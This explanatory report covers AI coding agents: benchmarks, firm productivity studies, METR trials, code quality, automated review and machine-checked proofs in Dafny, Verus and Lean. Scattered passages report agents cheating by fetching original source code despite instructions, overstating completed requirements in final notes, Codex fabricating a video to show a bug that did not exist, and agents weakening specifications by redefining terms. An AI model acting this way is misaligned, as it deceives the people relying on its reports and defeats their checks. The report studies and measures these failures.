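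A program can pass every test of its output even if its code is poorly organised, which can make it harder for people to maintain. The models in ProgramBench tended to put everything in one file and to write longer functions than people do. Carlini noticed that agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates.

### How much the models may have remembered

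Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. This suggests that memorization was not the main reason for their success, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped.

Changing the programming language makes direct copying harder, though a model could still remember the original's design. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400. When Yang and colleagues required a different language from the original's, scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose slightly for all three GPT models. The Claude models may have relied more on memory, or they may have been worse in the other languages.

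Agents sometimes look up the original code when they can. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the four for cheating on 20 to 36 per cent of the programs, mostly for finding the source code online. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Building without a program to copy

An existing program is an unusually complete specification, because it gives the right output for any input. C compilers are also well specified, by the language's published standard, large test suites and GCC. These experiments are therefore most relevant to work where an older version already exists. Genesis did this kind of work when it rewrote parts of MESA, a set of programs for modelling stars, from Fortran into Rust, though it had the original code and the agents in MirrorCode did not. The work took 33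 hours and cost $10.64. On six test calculations, the new code ran 1.5 to 6.9 times as fast as the original, with almost identical results.

Most new software starts from requests instead. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested nine models this way at Replit, a company whose users build software by instructing an agent. The models built 17 web products from a series of 241 feature requests. An AI agent then used each finished product in a browser and worked through an average of 32 checks per product.

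The three strongest models passed up to 98 per cent of the checks but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 per cent of builds, because a build must pass every check to count as fully working. Over three releases of one model family, the share of builds that fully worked on the first attempt rose from 3 to 53 per cent on the eight products that Replit has made public, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. But Catasta modelled the products on widely used software, so even here the models had some idea of what the result should look like.

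## Coding agents at work in companies: evidence from 718 firms

Work on a benchmark program ends once it is scored. In a company, engineers also review new code before adding it to the product, customers come to depend on it, and developers keep changing it for years. Reliability therefore includes whether extra code leads to finished features and whether people can still work with it later. A study of 718 firms found that coding agents increased the amount of code by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, but found no clear increase in finished work.

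### What changed when firms adopted AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The data cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, such as code changes on GitHub, tasks closed in the project tracker Jira and meetings in Google Calendar. They also include each firm's use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton distinguished agents from AI assistants, which only suggest code or answer questions while an engineer works.

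Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that have adopted a tool with firms that adopt it later or never. Comparing each firm only with itself before adoption would mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed in those years. For example, if engineers at one firm submit 100 pull requests a week before it adopts an agent and 135 a year later, while a similar firm without the agent goes from 100 to 112, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 23 pull requests a week.

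This comparison works only if both groups would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended heavily on how long each firm spent on legal checks, security approval and small trials, which plausibly had little to do with its growth. A firm that bought an agent while reorganising its engineering teams could still distort the estimate.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
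|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Jira tasks and projects completed | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant |

The figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely or never used the tools, so the effect on regular users was probably larger.

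The measure in the last row is the closest to what a firm sells. A Jira task closes when its code is in use, and an epic, a larger Jira item, closes when a whole project or feature is complete. The estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent in completed work. Agents might have led firms to take on bigger tasks, which would hide growth in a simple count, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. They found no change in the average predicted time. A count of tasks still does not measure improvements in how well each feature works.

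They found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total workforce. The estimate for engineers was much less precise, and they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so firms could have cut a tenth of their engineering jobs without the study detecting it.

### The queue for code review

Chen and Stratton traced the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

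Increases in pull requests and in revision rates compound to create more review work. For example, a team that submits 100 pull requests a week and must review 20 of them twice needs 120 reviews. If an agent raises submissions to 123 and 30 per cent need a second review, the team needs 160. With time for only 120 reviews, it can finish about 92 pull requests a week, down from 100. The revision rates in this example are invented. Chen and Stratton's estimates for completed work were slightly positive, so real reviewers probably coped better than this.

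Coding tools also leave steps other than review to people. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), writing and testing code takes roughly 25 to 35 per cent of software development time, and the rest goes on review, understanding requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If the share is 30 per cent, doing this work twice as fast shortens the whole job by 15 per cent, and doing it instantly would shorten the job by 30 per cent. Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, also reports that developers with AI write much more code without a matching increase in new software released, and attributes this to the steps that people still carry out.

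Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review also became a bottleneck at the company as its engineers began to produce more code.

### METR's trials with individual developers

Data on firms do not show how much time AI saves on a given task. METR tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025 (summary quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

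The developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. They mistook a slowdown for a speedup, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more developers were switching to agents. METR (2026) published the results in February.

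| Trial | Tools | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | The same | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

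Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves a developer 4 per cent of the time on nine five-hour tasks and shortens a tenth task from 20 hours to two. AI saves 30 per cent of the time over all ten tasks, but the trial measures a saving of only 4 per cent if the developer submits just the first nine.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026 and that its own estimates were likely too low, but it could not tell by how much. The 2025 result therefore holds for the tools and developers tested, but is poor evidence about current agents.

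METR's analysis of work that seven of its own staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 has the opposite bias. METR (2026) estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without the agent, but treated this as a soft upper bound because people give an agent the tasks that suit it, including some they would never have done by hand. For example, an interactive dashboard that would take days to build by hand counts as days saved, even if its owner would have managed well without one. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much time it saved them.

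### How much code AI writes at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the lines Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In September, the company added a different measure, saying that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work of developing its AI (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

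The share of lines written by AI doesn't measure how much more the company gets done. If engineers write as much code as before and an agent adds four times that amount, the AI share is 80 per cent, whether or not anyone needed the extra code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who added 100 lines a day in 2024 would now add 800, and if Claude wrote 80 per cent of them, 160 would remain. Few engineers can be writing more code by hand than they did before. Anthropic's explanation is that its method fails to attribute some of Claude's code to Claude, and that other programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80 per cent.

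Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR with which some colleagues disagree, tried to work out the real gain with a standard formula from economics:

research output = codeᵝ × other workᵝ′, where β′ = 1 − β

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β was one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

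The formula assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain falls to about 2.1. Kwa considers 1.83, a middle value, shaky. Some new code also has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. He settled on a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher. Anthropic's overall progress would speed up by less because it also depends on computing power. In April 2026, the company estimated that this speedup was well short of a doubling.

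Anthropic's staff have early access to its strongest models and know them well, which may explain part of the gap between the company's eightfold increase and the 30 per cent increase in Chen and Stratton's data. Those data end in March 2026 and average over hundreds of ordinary firms.

### Requirements scattered among colleagues

Before an engineer can write code, someone has to establish what it should do. Balzer argued in 1985 that an automatic programmer needs a way to acquire its specification. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested whether agents can acquire a specification in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what is going on.

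The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real codebases. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The important requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, and the agent can also search a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes. It has to ask the right people, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and hand it over with a final note.

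Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did best. They passed about 63 per cent of the tests for the requested changes, but fully completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments, respectively.

Some of the failures occurred because requirements were scattered among colleagues. Opus 5.5 sent 93 per cent of its first questions on a subject to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents did not follow up when a colleague put off answering.

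But when Xuan supplied all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests without completing any more assignments. Agents also left out requirements they had already obtained, and 31 per cent of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. A manager who relied on an agent's final note would often think unfinished work was ready to ship.

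Dijkstra's formula helps to explain why passing more tests did not lead to more completed assignments. If an assignment had 20 independent tests, raising the pass rate for each from 63 to 79 per cent would raise the chance of passing them all from about 0.01 to 0.9 per cent. In practice, failures tend to occur together. If they were independent, the leading agents would not have completed even seven assignments.

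Tests on realistic business tasks have produced similar gaps. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports that agents building payment systems for Stripe scored 78.1 per cent on average, but only 29.4 per cent of runs passed every required check. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs took ten tasks from companies' private code. One was to repair a billing service so that each business charged the right tax, which depended on the buyer's location, what the business sold and whether the buyer was exempt. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8 per cent of runs, though with so few tasks this figure is a rough indication at best.

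*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. A day counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the other 16 models solved less than 20 per cent. These results show that the strongest models can keep track of many obligations at once, but the scores don't carry over to programming because ORGWorld covers office work in general. Simulated colleagues may also be easier or harder to deal with than real ones, and newer models may already do better.

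### Insecure code and code that gets worse

Code that passes its tests can still be dangerous to run or hard to change. Kadam's October 2026 review of 628 studies collects much of the evidence.

The security problems that Pearce and colleagues found in Copilot's code persist in agents' code. Kadam found working but insecure code in about four out of ten tasks on SusVibes, a benchmark of real repositories. The original SusVibes study found that most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. In another benchmark, BaxBench, researchers attacked server programs that had passed their functional tests and broke into about half of them.

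Maintainability is harder to measure, but it matters more as agents build on their own work. SlopCodeBench has agents extend a program repeatedly and measures how wordy the code becomes and how far its structure deteriorates. Both measures worsened in most runs. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy and scored twice as badly on structure. Agents told to write clean code started with better code, but it deteriorated just as fast.

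This often happens through copying. An agent that has to support a second file format may duplicate the code for the first and change a few lines. The tests pass, but anyone who later fixes a bug in one copy has to remember to fix it in the other.

Signs of the same decline also appear outside benchmarks. One study in Kadam's review used a design like Chen and Stratton's to compare GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with projects that did not. Development in the adopting projects sped up a lot at first, but the gain faded. Their code stayed more complex, and automatic checkers kept finding more problems in it. The extra complexity may have slowed the developers down later, but their enthusiasm for the new tool may also have faded for other reasons.

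Kadam then compared ways of improving code quality on current models. When a single prompt asked for better code, automatic checkers found more problems in the result. With equal computing budgets, writing several versions and keeping the highest-scoring one matched or beat most of the more elaborate methods, including having a second AI agent review the code. Only one of 66 techniques clearly beat this approach, about as many as chance would produce. Stronger models wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not faster code.

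Anthropic is more optimistic about its own code. Many of its staff believe Claude's code was worse than their human colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. The company is judging its own product, and staff do not fully agree, but its engineers have to work with the code every day, so they have reason to notice if it is bad.

### Agents as testers and reviewers

If human review is the bottleneck, agents could take over more of the checking. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu argues that thorough testing now takes so little effort with agents that a company could ship code without human review and still get better quality.

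The argument rests on experience at Centaur, a hardware company where Luu worked until 2013. Centaur relied on fuzzing, in which a computer generates huge numbers of random inputs and looks for failures. It had no code review by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran the fuzzing around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Few software companies invested that much in testing, but an agent can now write and run a fuzzer for a small team.

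Luu reports that everyone who tried this approach found bugs immediately, including some that agents had missed when told only to look for bugs. Two programmers found faults in their own code, in the major web browsers and in the specification of HTML, the language of web pages. These are anecdotes from people who chose to try the method, and Luu has not compared it with human review in a controlled test. Fuzzing also has the missing-oracle problem, because a fuzzer can detect a crash but can't detect the wrong tax on an invoice unless someone has specified the tax rules.

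Anthropic has more systematic evidence on automated review. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. When Anthropic ran it on older changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of these bugs through, so an automated reviewer can catch bugs that people miss. But Anthropic does not report how many false alarms it would have raised, each of which would have taken up an engineer's time.

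Agents can also fix old problems that nobody had time for. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

An agent's own evidence still needs checking. Luu once had Codex find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video showing the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu could not reproduce the bug by hand. Codex had recorded the video in an artificial browser environment built to make the feature appear to break.

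## Code delivered with a machine-checked proof: Dafny, Verus and Lean

QA3 had to search for a proof to get a program, whereas a language model can write both together as text and leave a separate checker to verify them. In 2026, agents produced such proofs for an entire operating system kernel. But a proof guarantees only that the code meets its specification, and models often write specifications that are too weak.

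### Checking the maximum of a list

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program returns the largest number in a list a, whose length is written |a|:

```
method Maximum(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> m >= a[k]
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
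    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition. Anyone using the program must make sure it holds, which here means the list must not be empty. The "ensures" lines are the postcondition, which must then be true when the program finishes. The result must be at least as large as every element, and it must be in the list. The precondition and postcondition together form the specification.

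The "invariant" lines belong to the proof. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. This one means that m is in the list and is at least as large as the first i elements. The verifier cannot run the loop on lists of every length, so it proves three things instead:

1. The invariant is true at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first element.
2. If it is true before a round, it is still true afterwards. Either the next element is no larger than m, or the program replaces m with that element.
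3. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers every element and implies the postcondition.

Dafny turns these steps into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, the same kind of tool that checked candidate programs in syntax-guided synthesis. Dafny separately proves that the loop stops.

The solver can use only the invariant to reason about what the loop has done. If the programmer leaves out the last "invariant" line, Dafny rejects the program even though the code is correct. Finding a good invariant is often the hard part, much as finding the induction hypothesis was for QA3.

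Verus applies the same approach to Rust. In Lean, by contrast, the programmer writes a function and then a theorem stating that the function meets the specification. The proof consists of tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler ones, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the main obstacle as syntax in Dafny and Verus and as search in Lean.

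### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications, about half of them new or translated from another language, and tested nine models with a simple loop:

1. The prompt contains the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
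2. The model fills the gaps.
3. A script looks for known tricks. In Dafny, for example, a model could write "assume false", from which anything follows. In Lean it could write "sorry", which marks a missing proof.
4. The verifier checks the complete file. If it finds errors, they go into the next prompt. For most tasks, the model has five attempts.

If a model omitted the last invariant in the example above, Dafny would report that it could not prove the second postcondition, and the model could add the missing invariant. Sketch's checker returned an input on which the program failed, but a verifier's error message is more ambiguous, because the code may be wrong or the proof may just lack a step.

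| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one of the nine | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |

The success rates exclude specifications that failed quality checks. The Lean rates also exclude about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The models together solved 41.8 per cent of those tasks.

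Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote the code easily but had more trouble with the proofs. This favours Dafny, where the solver fills in much of the proof. Verus also uses a solver, but it checks programs that use fixed-size machine integers. A Dafny program that adds up a list can use integers of any size, while the Verus version must also prove that the total does not overflow. Verus is also newer, so models have trained on less of it. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training data consisted mostly of mathematical theorems. Someone writing Lean by hand also sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models received feedback only after each full attempt.

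### What changed in 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated the test on 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 in the 2025 loop | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in the 2025 loop, without reasoning | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent, 10 model calls per task | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent, 50 model calls per task | 95.0% |

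The agent could reason before answering, see all its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it does not show which mattered most. The model also mattered, since the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 57.0 per cent with 50 calls. A more complex system, in which one agent sent others to explore different strategies, solved 67.8 per cent with GPT-5.4, far fewer than the plain loop.

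Most of these tasks require a single function. VeriSoftBench instead uses proofs from existing Lean projects, and each proof depends on its project's own definitions. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested general coding agents on 100 VeriSoftBench tasks. Claude Code and Codex, without special tools for Lean, solved 93 to 100 of them, depending on the model and its settings. The cheapest of these runs cost $68 for all 100 tasks.

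Writing a whole project along with its proofs is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications within the 90-minute limit for each project, but completed only 27 projects. Most of the missing proofs depended on facts about the whole project that the agent would have had to find and prove first. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight projects and was often still writing proofs when time ran out. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

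### A verified operating system kernel

xv6 is a small operating system for teaching, with processes, files and support for several processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. They wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and an agent later ported it to Lean.

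The theorem is about the machine code, so it does not assume the compiler is correct. It covers every way the processors' steps can interleave, as well as power failures at any moment. For example, it implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a search program that comes with it. Grep stopped without warning when it reached a line of 1,023 or more characters. One kernel bug appeared only if one process created a file just as another deleted one, which testing would easily miss.

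For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that seL4, a kernel verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years of human effort. Two people working for 102 days is a little over half a person-year. The two proofs cover different kernels and properties, and the half-person-year figure excludes the cost of running the agents.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich guided the agents with prompts that came to about three times as much text as their paper. The agents were good at proofs but bad at choosing abstractions. In the file system, for example, they reasoned about individual blocks on the disk until Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and define the goal more precisely.

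*SafeJIT* (2026) builds on this work to verify a JavaScript engine of about 6,500 lines. The engine generates some of its machine code while it runs, so that code does not yet exist when the proof is finished.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

If a specification for the maximum of x and y omits "the result is x or y", the program |x| + |y| can be proved to meet it, even though it returns 8 for 3 and 5. The Dafny specification would have the same weakness without the line "ensures m in a". A program that adds up the absolute values of the elements would pass, and it would return 15 for the list 5, 3, 7.

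Some generated programs have no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a 2025 pipeline by Yue Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula that writes Python by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that they would stop and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that they returned the right answer. The model was following the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either.

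Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Of its fully verified programs, 11.5 per cent failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8 per cent did on another. Weak specifications are the most obvious explanation, but errors in translation or in the tests could also account for some of the failures.

On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 41 per cent of them also had specifications that passed a separate check. A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but the proof will not catch a later change that breaks the program.

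Other measurements show many faulty specifications. In a 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 got 72.6 per cent of the programs and 52.3 per cent of the specifications right on VERINA, a Lean benchmark that shares several authors with the later *Vero*. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of solved vericoding tasks and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had poor translations.

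Experts can miss such errors too. For a while, the xv6 project's theorem about crashes assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk instead of the one the crash had left, so it did not guarantee that files would survive. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that nobody had read in full. Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

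### Catching weak specifications

The fastest check flags a missing postcondition or one that never refers to the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues' version takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. It can reject a good postcondition written directly into the program, and it cannot determine whether a specification is strong enough.

The 41 per cent figure relies on a separate check, Post2Exe, from the Rust benchmark VeriContest. Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good postcondition accepts 7 and rejects 15, while the weak one accepts both. Because Post2Exe tests the specification, it finds only the weaknesses that the chosen outputs expose.

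A specification can also be impossible to meet. Without the line "requires |a| > 0", the Dafny program would have to return an element of an empty list. *Vero* lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible or that several contradict one another. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this method cannot detect a weak specification, because a weak specification is easy to meet.

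An agent may also change what a specification means by redefining a term in it. In Lean, "IsGreatest" means that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. Lwin points out that an agent could drop the second condition from the definition. The theorem would look the same, but a program that returned the first element of a list would satisfy it. Lwin's framework rejects such redefinitions, lists the assumptions behind each proof and has a second agent review the result. Listing the assumptions matters because some projects contain unproved lemmas. One agent solved all 100 VeriSoftBench tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 when Lwin disallowed proofs that relied on such lemmas.

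In a large system, proving one part correct also tests the specifications of the parts it depends on. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to prove the theorem about "echo hello world", they found that many of their specifications for the kernel's functions were too weak and had to strengthen them. People therefore need to check only the final theorem and the definitions it uses, not the specification of every function.

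### Can ordinary software have a specification?

Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that adding tests can never close the gap in correctness, and supports this with hand-formalized cases from SWE-bench. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that Amazon has used Dafny to verify the authorization logic of its cloud services, and that Intel has used it for encryption libraries.

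An incomplete specification can still be useful. One in *Vero* requires that a newly created bank account has a balance of zero. It doesn't cover interest or fees, but a proof rules out a wrong opening balance for every possible account. Agents that repair proofs also weaken the old objection that verified software is too expensive to change. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

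Specifications can be long, however. The theorem about the xv6 console rests on 4,627 lines of definitions and an existing processor model of over 21,000 lines. Much of this describes hardware and could be reused for other programs. But 1,591 lines define what the system may print in response to a few commands, and someone has to read them to know what the proof guarantees.

Even these definitions leave things out. The theorem limits what xv6 may print, but a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. It also does not rule out one process spying on another. In *Vero*, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct, which the specifications allowed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software that an agent wrote with proofs in SPARK, another verification language. The proofs failed to catch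 several critical defects.

For business software, someone also has to find out what the rules are. An agent could prove that every invoice follows a formal version of the tax rules, but someone would have to write that version and update it when the law changed. *SWE-CoWork* showed how much agents miss when requirements are scattered among colleagues. According to *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a set of notes on a talk about Verus, agents can write proofs for specifications that people wrote. If an agent also writes the specification and nobody validates it, the proof doesn't guarantee that the software does what people wanted.

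There is little direct evidence on whether asking agents for proofs improves everyday code. In *SaltBench*, Hickey (2026) had agents build five software components in Rust, with and without instructions to specify and verify their work in Verus. In the first experiment, verification raised the cost of every component, by less than 40 per cent for three and by almost 190 per cent for the most expensive. In later runs with more models, agents told to verify their code did worse on hidden tests more often than they did better. Hickey draws no conclusion about correctness because each condition had only three runs.
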